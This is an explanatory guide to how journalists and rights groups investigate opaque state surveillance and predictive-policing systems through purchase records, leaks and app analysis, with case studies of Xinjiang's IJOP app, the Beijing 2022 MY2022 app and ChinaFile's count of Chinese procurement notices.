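# Investigating opaque state AI systems from outside through leaks, app analysis and procurement records

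## What do outside investigators try to find out, and from what evidence?

Police and security agencies in many countries use software to decide whom to check and where to send patrols, and they often explain little about how it works. Journalists, academics and rights groups have tried to find out by reading purchase records, reverse-engineering officials' apps, studying leaked files and comparing a system's predictions with what later happened. The systems they have studied range from a crime-forecasting program in a New Jersey town to the platform that police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use to pick out people for investigation.

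### The parts of a system

Predictive policing is the use of data to flag people or places as likely to play a part in future crime or disorder. Ferris and Lyall (2025), in *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a survey of four European countries for the civil liberties group Statewatch, distinguish place-based systems, which forecast where crime will happen, from person-based ones, which score individuals as likely offenders or victims. Broader surveillance systems may forecast nothing and only record where people go and whom they meet, flagging whatever departs from a set pattern. In practice, predictive policing and broader surveillance overlap, and a system's name is a poor guide to what it does. According to the US National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), a workshop summary, the field lacks a precise definition and people often avoid the term even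 for systems that fit it. Searching a police force's documents for "predictive policing" can therefore turn up nothing even when the force has such a system.

These systems go by different names but have much the same parts: data sources, a central database, a rule or statistical model, alerts or maps, and officials who act on them. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson describes an early American tool of this kind. It took in calls to the police and the type, time and place of past crimes. It then calculated where similar offences were likely to follow, on the theory that some property crimes have "aftershocks" nearby, as earthquakes do. It marked these places on a map as squares 500 feet on a side, and officers were advised to patrol them or park a car there. The tool could also log how long officers stayed.

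A person-based system has the same parts, but their contents differ. Cameras, checkpoints and phone checks supply the data, the database ties it to an identity number, and the alert goes to an official who must visit or question someone. The rule that triggers the alert may be quite crude. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* reported in 2019 that one rule in Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) amounts to "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate". Ferris and Lyall write that in Europe, too, most data-based systems in policing and criminal justice use classic statistical methods and no AI. This simplicity helps investigators, because anyone who finds an if-then rule can write it down in a sentence, which is seldom possible with a trained model that has hundreds of variables.

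### Why the operator may disclose nothing

The operator of a system is the agency that runs it, not the company that supplied it. An operator can keep quiet about a system partly because there is so little for others to see. *Predictive Policing Systems*, an inventory of American systems by the nonprofit research group Upturn, compares them with body cameras. Passers-by can see a body camera, every officer needs training to use it, and its footage appears in court. A forecasting program may be one more piece of software on an analyst's computer in a central office, and even officers sent on patrol based on its forecasts may not know about it.

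The law often allows authorities to keep their systems secret. Human Rights Watch reports that China's Ministry of Public Security has no duty to tell the public, or any other government agency, about its surveillance. Authorities that automatically screen air passengers' booking records can withhold their criteria on grounds of law enforcement and national security, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), and passengers are mostly unaware of the screening. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has what Ferris and Lyall call "huge exemptions" for systems that detect, prevent or investigate crime. They also found that European authorities generally do not notify the people they profile.

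In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) identify three reasons operators usually give for opacity: people would game the system, the method is a trade secret, or the algorithm is too complex for anyone to explain. They accept each reason only within limits.

On one account, disclosing how a system works lets people game it in a seriously harmful way only if the system relies on a loose stand-in for what it is meant to measure and people can easily change the trait in question. The change must also improve their result without making them more deserving of it. People cannot game their age, their criminal record or the agency's choice of training data. In policing, this means the argument for secrecy is strongest for rules that measure criminality badly, such as flagging people for driving a relative's car, which they can easily avoid doing.

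Vendors bring the trade-secret argument into public policing through confidentiality terms in their contracts. Upturn found vendors that hid the information needed to assess their tools and required their police customers to hide it too. Cofone and Strandburg argue that when an agency commissions a custom system, the price already covers the invention, so the developer does not need secrecy to recover its costs. The trade-secret argument is stronger for off-the-shelf products sold to many buyers.

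As for complexity, they note that an agency can disclose a good deal about even an inscrutable model, including its error rates, without helping cheats or competitors. They worry more that secrecy also protects officials who chose badly or in their own interest. Technical illiteracy remains an obstacle even after disclosure, and Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) counts it as a form of opacity in its own right. Source code is public only in a limited sense if hardly anyone affected can read it.

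### Seven questions

"How does the system work?" is too broad a question to investigate. It breaks up into seven narrower ones, which call for different evidence.

1. Does the system exist? The answer may be "as a pilot", "under another name" or "until last year".
2. Who supplied it? The supplier's brochures, staff and other customers are then further places to look.
3. What data goes in? Ferguson stresses that a forecast built on arrests will differ from one built on calls for help, since some groups report crime more readily than others and police decide whom to arrest. Upturn found that almost no vendor specified which crime data it used.
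4. What rule or model produces a flag?
5. What do officials do with the flag? Ferris and Lyall list consequences that run from extra patrols and identity checks to home raids, detention and deportation.
6. How many people does it affect? There are at least three possible counts: everyone in the database, everyone whom the system flags, and everyone against whom officials then act. The first can be a whole population and the last a few hundred.
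7. How often is it wrong? A false positive is a person or place that the system flags and should not have flagged.

The last question is hard to answer because someone has to decide what "should" means. When a system forecasts crime in a place, an investigator can check whether anyone reported a crime there during the forecast period. But when police detain a person for what they might do, no later event can show whether the flag was right. Vendors' own figures are little help. Upturn quotes one company's claim to "predict more than twice as much crime", which gives no baseline for the comparison.

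### Kinds of evidence

Purchase records are often the easiest to get. An agency that wants equipment may have to publish a procurement notice, which announces what it wants to buy or has bought and sometimes includes a technical specification. Disclosed records are documents that an agency releases by choice or because a law, a court or a freedom of information request (a legal demand for records that a public body holds) obliges it to. For example, Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) examines gaps in the data protection impact assessment, a written account of privacy risks, for the London police's trial of software from the American company Palantir. Leaked files, such as emails, manuals and whole databases, reach investigators without the operator's consent.

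Investigators also examine the software itself, which in many systems consists of a client and a server. The client is the program on an official's phone or computer. It connects to the server, a central machine where the operator keeps the database and, usually, the rules for deciding whom to flag. An outsider may get hold of the client, since the operator has to give it to thousands of officials, but the server stays in the operator's building. Human Rights Watch had the IJOP app but no password, and did not connect to its servers, so the central system remained "largely a black box" to the organization.

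Investigators can examine a client through static or dynamic analysis, which OWASP's *Mobile Security Project Security Testing*, a guide from a software-security foundation, defines for mobile apps. Static analysis means reading the program without running it, either in its original source code or in code recovered from the finished app. Dynamic analysis means running the app on a real or simulated phone and studying what it stores and how it interacts with remote services. Static analysis can reveal menus and forms that the analyst could not open without a login, but it can also turn up leftover code that no official uses. Dynamic analysis shows what the app actually does, but only what the test triggers, which may be very little if the analyst cannot log in.

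Outputs are the predictions, scores or alerts that a system has produced. The news organisation The Markup found a set made for the police of Plainfield, New Jersey, in unsecured cloud storage. Testimony comes from officers, engineers and people affected by the system. Those affected may know exactly what happened to them but not why.

| Evidence | Questions it can help answer | What it usually leaves open |
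|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Existence, at least as an intention; supplier; planned data sources and functions | Whether anyone uses the system; the working rule; errors |
| Client software | Data that officials enter; categories on their menus; tasks they receive | Calculations on the server; number of people affected |
| Leaked files | Any of the seven, depending on the file | Whether the file is genuine, complete and current |
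| Disclosed records | Existence, supplier, official purpose, data, sometimes test results | Blacked-out passages; practice that departs from policy |
| Outputs | Number of flags; error rate, given a separate record of events; parts of the rule, by inference | What officials did with the flags |
| Testimony | Use and consequences; whether staff trusted the system | Scale; the rule, which few witnesses have seen |

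### From plan to effect

Before a state AI system affects anyone, an agency plans it, issues a tender (an invitation to companies to bid), signs a contract, has the equipment installed and puts it to use. The project can stall or shrink at any of these steps.

Suppose the police of an invented city, Norhaven, plan 300 cameras that recognise faces and send an alert when someone on a watchlist walks by. They publish a tender for all 300. The budget shrinks, and the winning company signs a contract for 200. Technicians install 150 before a dispute over cabling stops the work. The software runs, but nobody has loaded the watchlist, and the control room uses the pictures to monitor traffic. A researcher who has found only the tender might write that Norhaven tracks its residents with 300 cameras. The police did want that many, but only half are installed and none is checking faces against a watchlist.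 Two years later, an officer loads the list and patrols begin to stop people. The researcher still cannot learn from the tender how many people the police stopped, or how many of them were the wrong person.

ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society, studied Chinese surveillance purchases up to 2020 and warned that what officials propose, or even buy, does not reliably predict what they install or how well they use it. It collected 76,375 procurement notices but could identify only 22,061 as announcements of an awarded contract. A tender notice found on its own is therefore weak evidence that a contract was awarded. The remaining notices cannot be counted as failed tenders, however, because one purchase can generate several notices and some agencies never post the final one.

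Police in Plainfield bought forecasting software and fed it data, but The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that officials said the department rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. They said that if an officer turned up at a predicted location, it was coincidence. The contract and the predictions were real, but neither was evidence of what officers did.

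Evidence that police use a system doesn't show what effect it has. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told a National Academies workshop about an experiment in Philadelphia in which he and his colleagues randomly assigned small areas of the city to different responses to crime predictions. In some areas officers only knew about the prediction, in others police sent a marked or an unmarked car, and the rest were policed as usual. Violent crime did not differ between the groups. Property crime fell by 31% in the areas with marked cars, a difference of three crimes over three months. The police response therefore mattered at least as much as the forecast, and the percentage would have been misleading without the count.

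If a patrol stops somebody because of an alert, investigators can conclude that some system is installed and in use, even if no contract ever comes to light. This is safer than inferring from a contract that a system is in use. Ferris and Lyall note that agencies build some systems in-house or with academics, so there may be no tender to find. Finding no purchase records is therefore weak evidence that a force has no system.

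Investigators combine several kinds of evidence because one kind rarely covers more than a link or two. They also check the evidence in two ways. Authentication establishes that a leaked file is what its source says it is, for example that a spreadsheet came from a particular police bureau and nobody altered it. The *Berkeley Protocol*, the United Nations human rights office's guide to digital investigations, warns that material collected or preserved by unsound methods cannot count as reliable for establishing the facts of a case. Investigators must also check whether the contents are true, since an authentic memo can still contain a boast or a mistake.

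Investigators triangulate, which means they test a claim against several sources that do not depend on one another. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police state* (Kang, 2025) describes an Associated Press investigation that compared leaks with procurement bids, marketing material, public records and interviews with more than 100 people. The number of sources matters less than their independence. Ten news stories that repeat one police press release count as a single source, and if a company's brochure and an agency's tender contain the same paragraph, either the company or the agency probably copied it from the other.

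## What can a police app reveal about the system behind it?

In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials in Xinjiang use to send information to the IJOP and receive tasks from it. The organization says the app was publicly available at the time. It had no login, so it could examine only the app itself (version 2.1.2.7762, published on 20 November 2017). From this it worked out much of what officials record about people and whom the system sends them to investigate.

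### Opening the screens without a login

Human Rights Watch began reverse engineering the app on its own, then brought in Cure53, a security company in Berlin. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) describes ten days of work paid for by the Open Technology Fund, an American organization that supports internet freedom.

An Android app is distributed as compiled code, which is hard for people to read. A decompiler turns it back into something close to what the programmers wrote, with many of their names for things intact. The form for people who have stayed abroad too long is called "OverduePersonAddFeedActivity" ("activity" is Android's word for a screen). An officer would reach this form by logging in and tapping through menus. Cure53 altered the app so that an analyst could open any screen directly, then opened the screens one by one with typed commands. It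 also gave Human Rights Watch a copy with English labels and a guide to the commands, so that people who knew Xinjiang could explore the app themselves.

Investigators used local knowledge to correct their reading of the code, and vice versa. Human Rights Watch had guessed that a form for "tools" was about implements for sharpening things, but Cure53 read the code behind it and found that the form lists software installed on a phone.

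Some screens came up empty or crashed because they needed a logged-in user or data from the server, so the analysts had only the code for these. One of Cure53's most productive steps was a plain text search for every line that adds a value to the message a form sends. The search showed that the form for people abroad sends the officer's identity and the phone's coordinates, neither of which appears on the screen. Cure53 also used a rule of thumb to tell which way information flows. If a screen has fields to fill in and a submit button, an officer is reporting something; if the text is fixed, it probably came from headquarters.

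The team took care not to alert whoever maintained the app or its servers, and nobody observed the app exchanging real data with the IJOP. Cure53 therefore rated how certain it was of each of its 24 findings.

| Grade | What it means | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | Code and screen clearly indicate a human rights violation | 3 | Form for blood type and political views |
| Evident | Code strongly suggests a violation | 1 | List of messaging apps and VPNs |
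| Assumed | Signs of a violation, but the context is unknown | 15 | Form for bank accounts |
| Unclear | Nothing confirmed the suspicion | 5 | Code for looking up book titles |

The counts come from the headings of the findings; Cure53's introduction gives four proven cases, not three. A bigger problem is that the scale grades both whether a feature exists and whether it violates anyone's rights. The bank form is graded only "Assumed", although Cure53 opened it and confirmed in the code that it takes the name of the bank, the account number and the officer's notes. The doubt is about whether the form violates anyone's rights, which a security company is not well placed to judge, as Cure53 acknowledges. The evidence under each grade is therefore a better guide to what the app can do than the grade itself.

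### Whose app it was

The analysts also had to show that the app was authentic. A copyright line in the file named HBFEC, a communications company in Hebei province, but this was weak evidence because anyone can type a company's name into a file. The digital certificate was much stronger evidence. Android accepts an app only if its developer has signed it with a private key, and the matching certificate is included in the app. Human Rights Watch found the same certificate in another app that HBFEC had officially released, so HBFEC signed both unless someone else had its key.

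The state-owned military contractor CETC owned HBFEC outright when the app was developed. Purchase notices for the IJOP name a different CETC subsidiary as the supplier, so the app and the notices separately link the system to CETC. Human Rights Watch wrote to the chairmen of CETC and HBFEC in February 2019 asking them to confirm their part in the system, but had received no reply when it published.

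It also showed the screenshots to a man familiar with the app, who recognized it. He was a single witness whom the organization had already interviewed for its earlier work on the IJOP, so his word alone is weak evidence. But local governments in Xinjiang had published articles about training officials to use an IJOP app, and one included a photograph of officials using it to collect villagers' details. Together with the certificate, this evidence leaves little reason to doubt that the app is genuine.

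### What officials record

Officials use the app to collect personal data, report things they find suspicious, and carry out "investigative missions" sent by the central system. Human Rights Watch took the names of these functions from a screen that shows supervisors how many tasks of each kind their subordinates have completed.

To collect data, an official first picks the setting from a menu. The choices include home visits, the street and "political education camps", where the authorities detain Uyghurs and other Muslims. The official then enters the person's height, blood type, political affiliation and other details, all tied to the national identity number. For some settings, the official must also say whether the person belongs to one of 36 "person types", the last of which is "other". The list includes unofficial imams, people who went on the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission,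 families with more children than the law allows, people who gave up their smartphones, people who do not socialize with neighbours and seldom use the front door, and people who know welding and how to make explosives.

Human Rights Watch could not get this second page to display, so it reconstructed the page from code, and the reconstruction may contain errors. The code defines a database table with columns for a person's "religious atmosphere" and, apparently, the reason for their re-education. Cure53 did not find either term used on any screen and thought headquarters probably supplied the values. Human Rights Watch, however, lists "religious atmosphere" among the information officials collect. Either could be right, because a column shows that the developers planned to store something, but not who enters it or whether anyone does.

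The best-known finding, the list of 51 internet tools, raises a similar question. On certain missions, officials must log whether a person uses any of these tools and, if so, the account name. The list includes WhatsApp, Telegram, Skype, iMessage and many VPNs, which hide a user's traffic and can get round China's internet controls. Human Rights Watch says the app labels these tools "suspicious". In the code that Cure53 reproduces, the list has the neutral name "network_tool", and Cure53 suggests that it may be meant to build a general picture of what software someone knows and uses. Cure53 adds that the code "does not reveal what happens with the report next".

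Inzhu (a pseudonym), a former teacher who had left Xinjiang, told Human Rights Watch that officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and demanded a receipt to show that it had come preinstalled. She sent one, but shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a political education camp. Her account shows that officials treated WhatsApp as a matter for investigation, which supports the harsher reading of the app's list, though it does not establish that the list played any part in his detention.

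The app also monitors the officials who use it. It logs their GPS position whenever they submit something. A screen called "my score" rates their progress, and another called "leader supervision" lets superiors follow it. An official whose score depends on completed tasks has a reason to complete them, whether or not the person they visit seems to be a threat. Human Rights Watch quotes one official lamenting that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the IJOP that their eyes were red. The code does not show what happened to officials with low scores.

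### Whom the system sends them to see

The missions reveal the most about the central system, because they begin there. Each kind of mission has its own alert screen and its own form for the officer's reply. Human Rights Watch used these to compile a list of the people who interest the authorities:

- people who have moved into or out of the area where they are registered
- people who have gone abroad "for too long"
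- people whose household uses an unusual amount of electricity
- people whose phone, identity card or vehicle has gone "off-grid", so that the system has lost track of it
- people who use a phone, card or car registered to someone else
- people linked to someone in another suspect group, such as relatives of a person who has opened a new phone account.

The alerts also show where the data comes from. An officer investigating electricity use sees the dates and the meter reading before questioning anyone, so the IJOP must receive data from the electricity supply. Other parts of the code refer to parcels, including X-ray photographs of their contents. Alerts about people who pass through checkpoints refer to the identifying numbers of their phones as well as their faces and identity cards. Human Rights Watch concluded from this, and from purchase documents that describe "data doors" at checkpoints,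 that some checkpoints read those numbers from people's phones without telling them. This reasoning is sound but limited. A form that displays a meter reading needs a source for it, but that source might cover one city or the whole region.

The code provides three responses to people picked out at a checkpoint: collect information, hold for questioning, or arrest at once. Cure53 reproduces part of the form that officers fill in afterwards. If the panel for immediate arrest is on the screen and the officer has not ticked its box, the app prompts the officer to confirm that the arrest has taken place. Cure53 saw signs that headquarters sets the instruction to arrest but thought officers might be able to edit it, so the app does not settle the important question of who decides on an arrest.

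Human Rights Watch also took the app's contents to suggest that countering genuine terrorism is not a central goal of the IJOP. The word "terrorism" seems to appear on only one feedback form, and most of the behaviour that triggers a mission has no clear link to violence. The second observation supports the conclusion far better than the first, because words missing from the client may still be on the server. For example, Human Rights Watch knew from earlier research that the authorities held Uyghurs' links to 26 "sensitive countries" against them, and it asked Cure53 to find the list. Cure53 did not find it, and pointed out that the app might refer to the countries by internal codes.

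### One rule, read closely

The rule about people who drive cars registered to someone else is worth examining in detail because its parts are in different places.

Since July 2016, drivers at some petrol stations in Xinjiang have had to swipe their identity cards before they can fill up, while a camera system reads the number plate. This identifies both the buyer and the car's owner. If they are different people, the IJOP sends a nearby official an alert about a "mismatch between the person and the vehicle", with the time and frequency of the visits. The official must find out why and choose a reason from a menu: the driver borrowed the car, bought or sold it, rented it, hired it, or "other". The official then decides whether the case is suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

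The code makes it certain that the November 2017 version had a screen for this alert and a reply form that called for an investigation. It is also strong evidence that the authorities considered driving someone else's car a reason to question people, since the developers would otherwise have had little reason to include a menu of excuses for it.

The comparison, however, takes place on the server. Human Rights Watch convincingly inferred it from what the alert displays, but the exact condition that triggers an alert is unknown. Suppose drivers in one county fill up 10,000 times a day, and one time in fifty the car is borrowed. A rule that flags every mismatch would produce 200 alerts a day. If the server instead waited until the same driver had filled up the same car five times, or ignored married couples, there might be only a handful. Officials would see the same alert and fill in the same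 form under any of these rules, so the app doesn't show which one the server uses.

An analyst also can't learn from the app how officials answer its questions. They might tick "borrowed" and close nearly every case, or they might send many people on to the police. The form has a box for further investigation, but no record of how often officials tick it. Witnesses can describe individual cases. A student whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said that her mother bought a SIM card with her son's identity card, and that two days later the authorities detained both of them for buying it and using it to call her abroad. Her account is consistent with the app's alert for phones registered to someone else, but it is equally consistent with the police listening to the family's calls. Counting how often a flag led to detention requires records from the operator's side, such as the Aksu List, a leaked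 police list of detainees.

Human Rights Watch was cautious about inferring the sophistication of the whole system from the app's rules. It wrote that much of the IJOP "appears to function as simple conditional statements" and that it could not tell how far the central system used big-data methods. A phone app would look much the same whether a crude rule or a complicated model had produced the alert, although the visible reasons, such as a mismatch or a long trip, make a crude rule more likely.

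### Code that nobody runs

The main risk in static analysis is being misled by leftover code, which builds up because developers abandon features, include whole libraries to use one function, and disable code without deleting it.

Human Rights Watch mistook such code for code in use in the first edition of its report, published on 2 May 2019. It had found code from Face++, a facial recognition product of the Chinese company Megvii, and wrote that the app used it to compare people's faces with their identity card photographs. The report included Megvii's statement, made the day before publication, that it had no relationship with the IJOP. On 27 May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Corrections*, Megvii reported from an analysis of its own access logs that the Face++ account in the code had never been active. Human Rights Watch then examined the code again and confirmed that it belonged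 to the log-in function and did not work. It corrected the report and removed Megvii's name from its recommendations.

BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* noted that the American government was said to be considering adding Megvii to a list of banned companies. This gave Megvii an interest in clearing itself, so its logs alone would have been poor evidence. The correction is credible because Human Rights Watch could check the claim against the file it already had, though it could have done so before publication. The app does contain working functions for comparing faces with identity photographs, so the error was about who supplied the facial recognition, not whether the app had it.

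Cure53 avoided a similar mistake. Human Rights Watch had noticed code for searching the contents of books and wondered whether police scanned books to look for banned titles. Cure53 found nothing in the rest of the program that used it. The code carries the name of ZXing, a common barcode-scanning library, so the developers most likely copied in the library for some other purpose.

The organizers of the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing required everyone attending the Games to install MY2022, an app that combined health declarations with chat, news and navigation. In *Cross-Country Exposure*, a study for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Knockel (2022) found a file called "illegalwords.txt" in the Android version. It held 2,442 keywords, mostly in simplified Chinese with a few in Tibetan, Uyghur and other languages. They included swear words and terms for illegal goods, but also the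 names of Xi Jinping and the Dalai Lama, and the Uyghur for "the Holy Quran".

Knockel found no feature that used the list to censor anything. The app contained functions to apply the list, but nothing seemed to call them. This code was closer to use than the book-search code because the app included both the list and the means to enforce it. In *How the Beijing 2022 app leaves Olympians at risk*, an article by the German broadcaster DW, Knockel stressed that the app could already read the file and apply it.

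It is unclear why the list was idle. Knockel suggests that the developers may have left it unconnected by accident, or turned it off either to hide the extent of Chinese censorship from foreign visitors or because the International Olympic Committee had pressed them to. Some caution is needed about whether it was idle at all, because Knockel managed to create an account only on the iPhone version, while the list was in the Android one. The finding that nothing called the functions therefore seems to rest on reading the Android code, without a test in which a logged-in user sends a forbidden word and checks whether it arrives. The app had a censorship list and the code to apply it, but there is no evidence that it censored anyone's messages.

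### What running an app adds

Dynamic analysis avoids the problem of dead code and can produce firm findings, as the MY2022 study shows. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and the app should refuse to continue if the certificate is false. An analyst can test this by placing a computer between the phone and the server and having it present a false certificate. Knockel found that MY2022 failed to validate the certificates of at least five servers. One of these received health declarations, so an attacker on the same network could have read users' passport details and medical histories. The app also sent the names of message senders and recipients without encryption.

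Knockel reported the flaws to the organizers on 3 December 2021 and had received no reply when the study appeared on 18 January. Knockel also tested a new version of the app released in the meantime and found that it still had the flaws and that its new health-code feature had the same weakness.

But even a repeatable test does not reveal a motive. Knockel thought it unlikely that the Chinese government had weakened the encryption to spy on visitors, since the health forms went to the government anyway and a weak connection could only help others read them. Poor security is also common in Chinese apps. Alternatively, the developers may have disabled the check so that the app would work on office or café networks that intercept encrypted traffic.

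Dynamic analysis also cannot trace data past the first server. An analyst can see that a phone sends a list of installed apps to a certain address, but not whether the server there passes the list to another agency. This limit matters for a study of the National Anti-Fraud Centre app, which China's Ministry of Public Security released in March 2021 to warn people about scams and let them report fraud. Unlike the IJOP app, it runs on ordinary people's phones.

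Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* (2024), a study of digital surveillance in Tibet written with the London group Tibet Watch, began with the account of a Tibetan refugee from Golog, in Qinghai province. He said that police at a checkpoint made him install a police app when he was on his way home from school for the holidays, and that anyone who had deleted it by the next checkpoint had to install it again. Turquoise Roof then ran a dynamic analysis of the Android and Windows versions. It reports that the app can access sensitive data and control key functions of the device. The app can also scan for other software on the phone. To register, users must hold up their identity card while the app captures their face.

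An app's access to a phone's sensors and data shows what it can collect, but the app may have innocent uses for that access. According to MY2022's privacy policy, for example, a speech-technology company receives audio when people use the translation service, which needs a microphone to work. To show surveillance, an analyst has to show that the app collects data its stated purpose does not require, or find out how someone later used the data.

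The Turquoise Roof study claims more than a test on a phone can show. Its introduction says it explored how the app's data "might connect" to wider police databases. Its summary says that the data "could extend beyond" the detection of fraud, but the next sentence refers to "integration with databases managed by the Criminal Investigation Bureau" as if this were established. A transfer between two police databases would not show up on the user's phone, so the link is an inference from who runs the app. It is plausible, because a division of the same bureau developed the app. The study also states that the app's access is "being used for invasive surveillance", whereas Tibetan Review notes that the study did not set out to show that the app was actively targeting Tibetans.

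Turquoise Roof compared its results with an earlier, more comprehensive static analysis by the Open Technology Fund. The check is sensible but partial. In a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, wkrp (2024) quotes the earlier report as covering only the iPhone version, and its auditors as saying that they ran into regional blocks because they had no Chinese phone number. So the two teams examined different programs, and apps with the same name can behave differently on different phones.

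The refugee's testimony is the best evidence that police in one part of Tibet forced people to install the app, and the tests show what the app could access once installed. To show that its data ends up in a police database used against Tibetans, investigators would need evidence from the system that receives the data, such as a technical specification that lists the app as a source.

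## What do China's purchase records show?

Specifications for police databases sometimes become public because Chinese law requires agencies to keep and publish records of bids. Many of these records appear on the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a national website with notices going back to 2001. Researchers have used them to reconstruct individual systems, including the IJOP, and to count purchases across the country.

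### The trail a purchase leaves

An agency first announces what it wants to buy, how much it plans to spend and how companies can bid. It may then post changes, and at the end it should name the winner. The website has a separate page for each phase, so a researcher who has found a tender can look for the matching award. Agencies leave most of this work to middlemen, companies that handle the bidding, post the notices and write the annexes, according to ChinaFile.

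The annexes to procurement notices often contain far more than the notices. A notice may give little beyond a type of equipment and a sum, while an annex can run to hundreds of pages and include a contract template, a list of required functions and sometimes the officials' reasons for buying. The sum in a notice can also be misleading. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* describes a notice from Shawan county in Xinjiang that listed a budget of 0 renminbi, while its annex put the cost at 105.1 million, to be paid by a public-private partnership.

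Manufacturers' names are also easy to miss. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* explains that agencies usually buy equipment through third parties, so searching the notices for a foreign brand may find nothing even when an annex names its products.

### Counting 76,000 notices

ChinaFile's researchers, who could not report from inside China, began with two lists of keywords. One contained terms for the surveillance of public spaces, from "facial recognition camera" to the names of national campaigns such as Project Sharp Eyes. The other contained purchasers that monitor the public as part of their work, such as police bureaus and the Communist Party's political and legal commissions. A procurement notice had to match both lists, with the purchaser keyword appearing in the field for the purchaser's name. This excluded irrelevant notices, but also missed surveillance purchases by agencies that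 were not on the list.

The researchers then used one program to match notices to places, using an official list of place names down to village level, and another to extract prices where possible. Some keywords also matched unrelated notices. For example, *ping'an* is part of the Chinese name of the Safe Cities surveillance campaign, but it also means "peaceful" and occurs in many place names. When comparing spending, the researchers replaced it with five narrower phrases and counted only notices with a keyword in the title.

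Finally, ChinaFile read the documents closely. It had collected annexes for only about 7,000 notices, one in eleven, and only several hundred notices explained the purchase at any length. Its account of official thinking therefore comes from the minority of offices that wrote down their reasons.

ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that the number of surveillance notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent from 2010 to 2019, or about twenty notices in 2019 for every one in 2010. Some of this growth could reflect more complete posting. One purchase can produce several notices, so an agency that starts posting all of them raises its count without buying more. Older notices have also had more time to disappear from the website, which could lower the counts for earlier years.

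The obvious check is to compare surveillance notices with all notices on the website. If the total had grown fivefold over the same years, surveillance notices would have grown only fourfold relative to the total. Even this comparison would not separate better posting from increased buying, since the government may also have bought more of everything. ChinaFile made such a comparison for a dip in late 2019 and early 2020, and found that notices of all kinds had fallen too. It does not give the yearly totals needed to repeat this check for the whole decade, so how much of the growth comes from better posting is unknown.

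Purchases almost certainly grew. In 2015 nine government and Party bodies called for more video surveillance of public places, and the government aimed to cover all "key public spaces" by 2020. In ChinaFile's data, one contract award contained the phrase "human face" in 2009, compared with about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019. But quoting the 1,900 percent figure as the growth of surveillance is a mistake, because it combines growth in purchases with growth in the posting of purchase records.

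Comparisons between provinces are even less reliable. Provinces differ in how diligently they post notices, and the dataset omits any that appeared only on provincial websites. Only 176 of the 76,375 notices come from Xinjiang, which makes surveillance there look light even though it was growing faster than anywhere else. ChinaFile suspects that officials in Xinjiang deleted notices after press reports.

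### Three hundred cameras in Xiqiao

In July 2019, the "stability maintenance" office in Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong province, posted a procurement notice for a "portrait perception network" of 300 cameras that work with facial recognition software. The notice also covered poles, lights and rented fibre-optic cable. Its supplementary documents explained how to decide where to put the cameras.

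The planners listed food, clothing, housing and transport as basic needs and added five "quality-of-life" needs, including healthcare, finance and entertainment. Because everyone has to go somewhere to meet these needs, they planned to put cameras at the entrances of grocery shops, restaurants, bus stations, kindergartens, cinemas and a martial arts gym.

The planners also sorted places by how easily a camera could capture a face there. At "core" points, such as security checks, people queue and pass one at a time. "Key" points, such as shopping malls and hospitals, have wide passages and disorderly crowds. "Auxiliary" areas, such as pavements and scenic spots, often have no single way in or out. ChinaFile followed the planned locations up the mountain and counted ten places where a camera could photograph a visitor's face, the last beside a statue of the goddess Guanyin at the summit.

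This is good evidence of the plan's purpose. Xiqiao's planners started from where everybody goes, rather than from where crimes happen, as police looking for known criminals might have done. They hoped for a "breakthrough in addressing the difficult problem of how to control people". The plan does not show how many of the 300 cameras were installed, or how often the software recognised the right person.

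### Reconstructing a police database

Purchase records can describe a system's cameras and also reveal what goes into its central database, which an analyst of a police app can only infer. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018), a news release published a year before the organization's study of the IJOP app, relied on procurement notices that the Xinjiang police had posted since August 2016. The notices confirmed that the IJOP existed and who supplied it, and they listed its data sources.

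The IJOP takes in pictures from cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, in places such as schools, supermarkets and the homes of religious figures. "Wifi sniffers" collect the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints and the entry systems of gated communities supply number plates and identity card numbers. The platform also sends vehicle checkpoints "predictive warnings" about people to stop.

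Human Rights Watch drew other parts of its account from official reports and interviews. The reports added vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal records to the list of the IJOP's data sources. The evidence linking the system to detention came mainly from the interviews, which were more specific about consequences than the purchase notices. Two interviewees had seen the IJOP generate on-screen lists of people for the police to round up, and one of them said that police detained and investigated those on the lists.

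Human Rights Watch was also careful not to attribute too much to the IJOP. A press article described a "big data platform" in one Xinjiang county that would send officers to visit a person who normally bought 5 kilograms of fertilizer and suddenly bought 15. The article did not name the platform, and Human Rights Watch presented it separately from the IJOP. The organization also said it was unclear whether the IJOP connected to police databases of DNA, voice samples and fingerprints.

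The app's checkpoint form later confirmed part of what the purchase records showed. The police had asked for checkpoints that receive warnings, and a programmer had built a form for acting on those warnings. Together, the request and the form are much stronger evidence that the function existed than either would be alone.

Turquoise Roof used a single purchase to trace a police database in Tibet, whose name translates as the Tibet Underworld Criminal Integrated Intelligence Application Platform. "Underworld" covers more than gangs, since in 2018 the regional police described support for the Dalai Lama's proposal for Tibetan autonomy as a form of organised crime. In 2020 they invited one supplier to upgrade the platform, with a budget of 900,000 renminbi. The purchase notice came with a 107-page description of the system, which is no longer online. Another research team had retrieved the description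 and shared a copy with Turquoise Roof, which offers it to researchers on request.

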